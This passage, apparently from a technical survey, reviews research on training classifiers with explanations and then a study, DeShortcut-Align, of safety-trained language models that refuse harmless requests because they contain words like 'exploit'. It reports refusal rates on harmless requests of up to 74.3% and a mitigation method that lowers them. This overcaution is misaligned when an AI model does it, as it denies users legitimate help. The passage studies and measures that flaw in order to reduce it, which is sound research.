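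Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, compared training on explanations with training on answers alone. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from 2023, on 18 datasets. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, and the researchers kept only those that led to the correct answer. The fine-tuned model wrote its reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose by more than 40% on all four sets of maths problems but fell on 11 of the 18 datasets. The benefit was greater on harder tasks. The pattern was the same with several other models and with two stronger models writing the explanations, though all of these were much weaker than the reasoning models of 2026.

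For text classification, this is a warning that adding explanations can do harm. It provides little evidence about spurious cues, because most of the tests used data from the same source as the training data. When Zhu and colleagues trained on several tasks at once, explanations still helped some tasks and harmed others, and these were the same tasks as before.

In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) did test on new data. They trained T5-Large and OLMo-7B to give a label and an explanation, then evaluated them on 19 datasets for judging sentence pairs, checking facts and finding false statements in summaries. A few examples often worked about as well as a full training set. When the training data came from a fact-checking collection, for example, T5's results levelled off after two examples per label. The choice of source dataset mattered more than the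 choice of examples within it. Models that predicted labels more accurately also tended to write explanations that a separate scoring model rated more acceptable.

The baselines in that study also learned from explanations, so the comparison cannot show whether the explanations themselves improved accuracy on new data. Yang and colleagues do cite a 2022 study by Alexis Ross and colleagues (not the team behind the 2017 gradient penalty), which found that learning to write explanations made models more robust to spurious cues when there was little training data. Evidence spans also often bring the largest gains on new data when the training set is small.

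### Words that trigger a refusal

Spurious cues also affect the decision whether to answer a request at all. Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, and words such as "exploit" are common in those requests. The model may then refuse a harmless question that contains the same word. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, look for these words by masking each word of a harmful request in turn and measuring how much the probability of the refusal changes:

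$$s_i = \left|\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}\Big[\log p(y_t \mid x \text{ with word } i \text{ masked}) - \log p(y_t \mid x)\Big]\right|$$

The sum runs over the tokens $y_t$ of the refusal, and $|A|$ is the number of these tokens. The score is an occlusion attribution, but it isn't part of the training loss. Instead, GPT-4o writes harmless requests that contain the highest-scoring words, for example about defending a system against an attack, and the model trains on helpful answers to them. This resembles training on edited pairs, since the suspicious words now occur in both harmful and harmless requests. A penalty on the words' attributions would also discourage the model from using them where they help identify harm.

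A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 refused 1.7% of harmless requests before safety training. Safety training raised this rate to 48.7% with supervised fine-tuning and 74.3% with reinforcement learning. The full method, which also trains the model to ignore the formatting around a request, lowered these rates to 33.7% and 31.0%. With reinforcement learning, nearly all of the improvement came from the harmless requests, because the rate was still 70.0% without them.

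Liu and colleagues also varied how they chose the words, using supervised fine-tuning without the part that deals with formatting.

| Words used in the harmless requests | Harmless requests refused (%) | Harmful requests blocked (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| No added requests | 48.7 | 90.2 |
| Random words | 35.3 | 80.2 |
| Highest gradients | 34.3 | 80.1 |
| Highest attention | 32.7 | 85.3 |
| Highest masking scores | 28.0 | 85.9 |

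Using random words gave about two thirds of the reduction in mistaken refusals, so training on harmless requests of any kind accounted for much of the benefit. With the masking scores, the model refused fewer harmless requests and blocked more harmful ones than with random words. Using gradients, the basis of the 2017 penalty, to choose what to train on worked hardly better than using random words.
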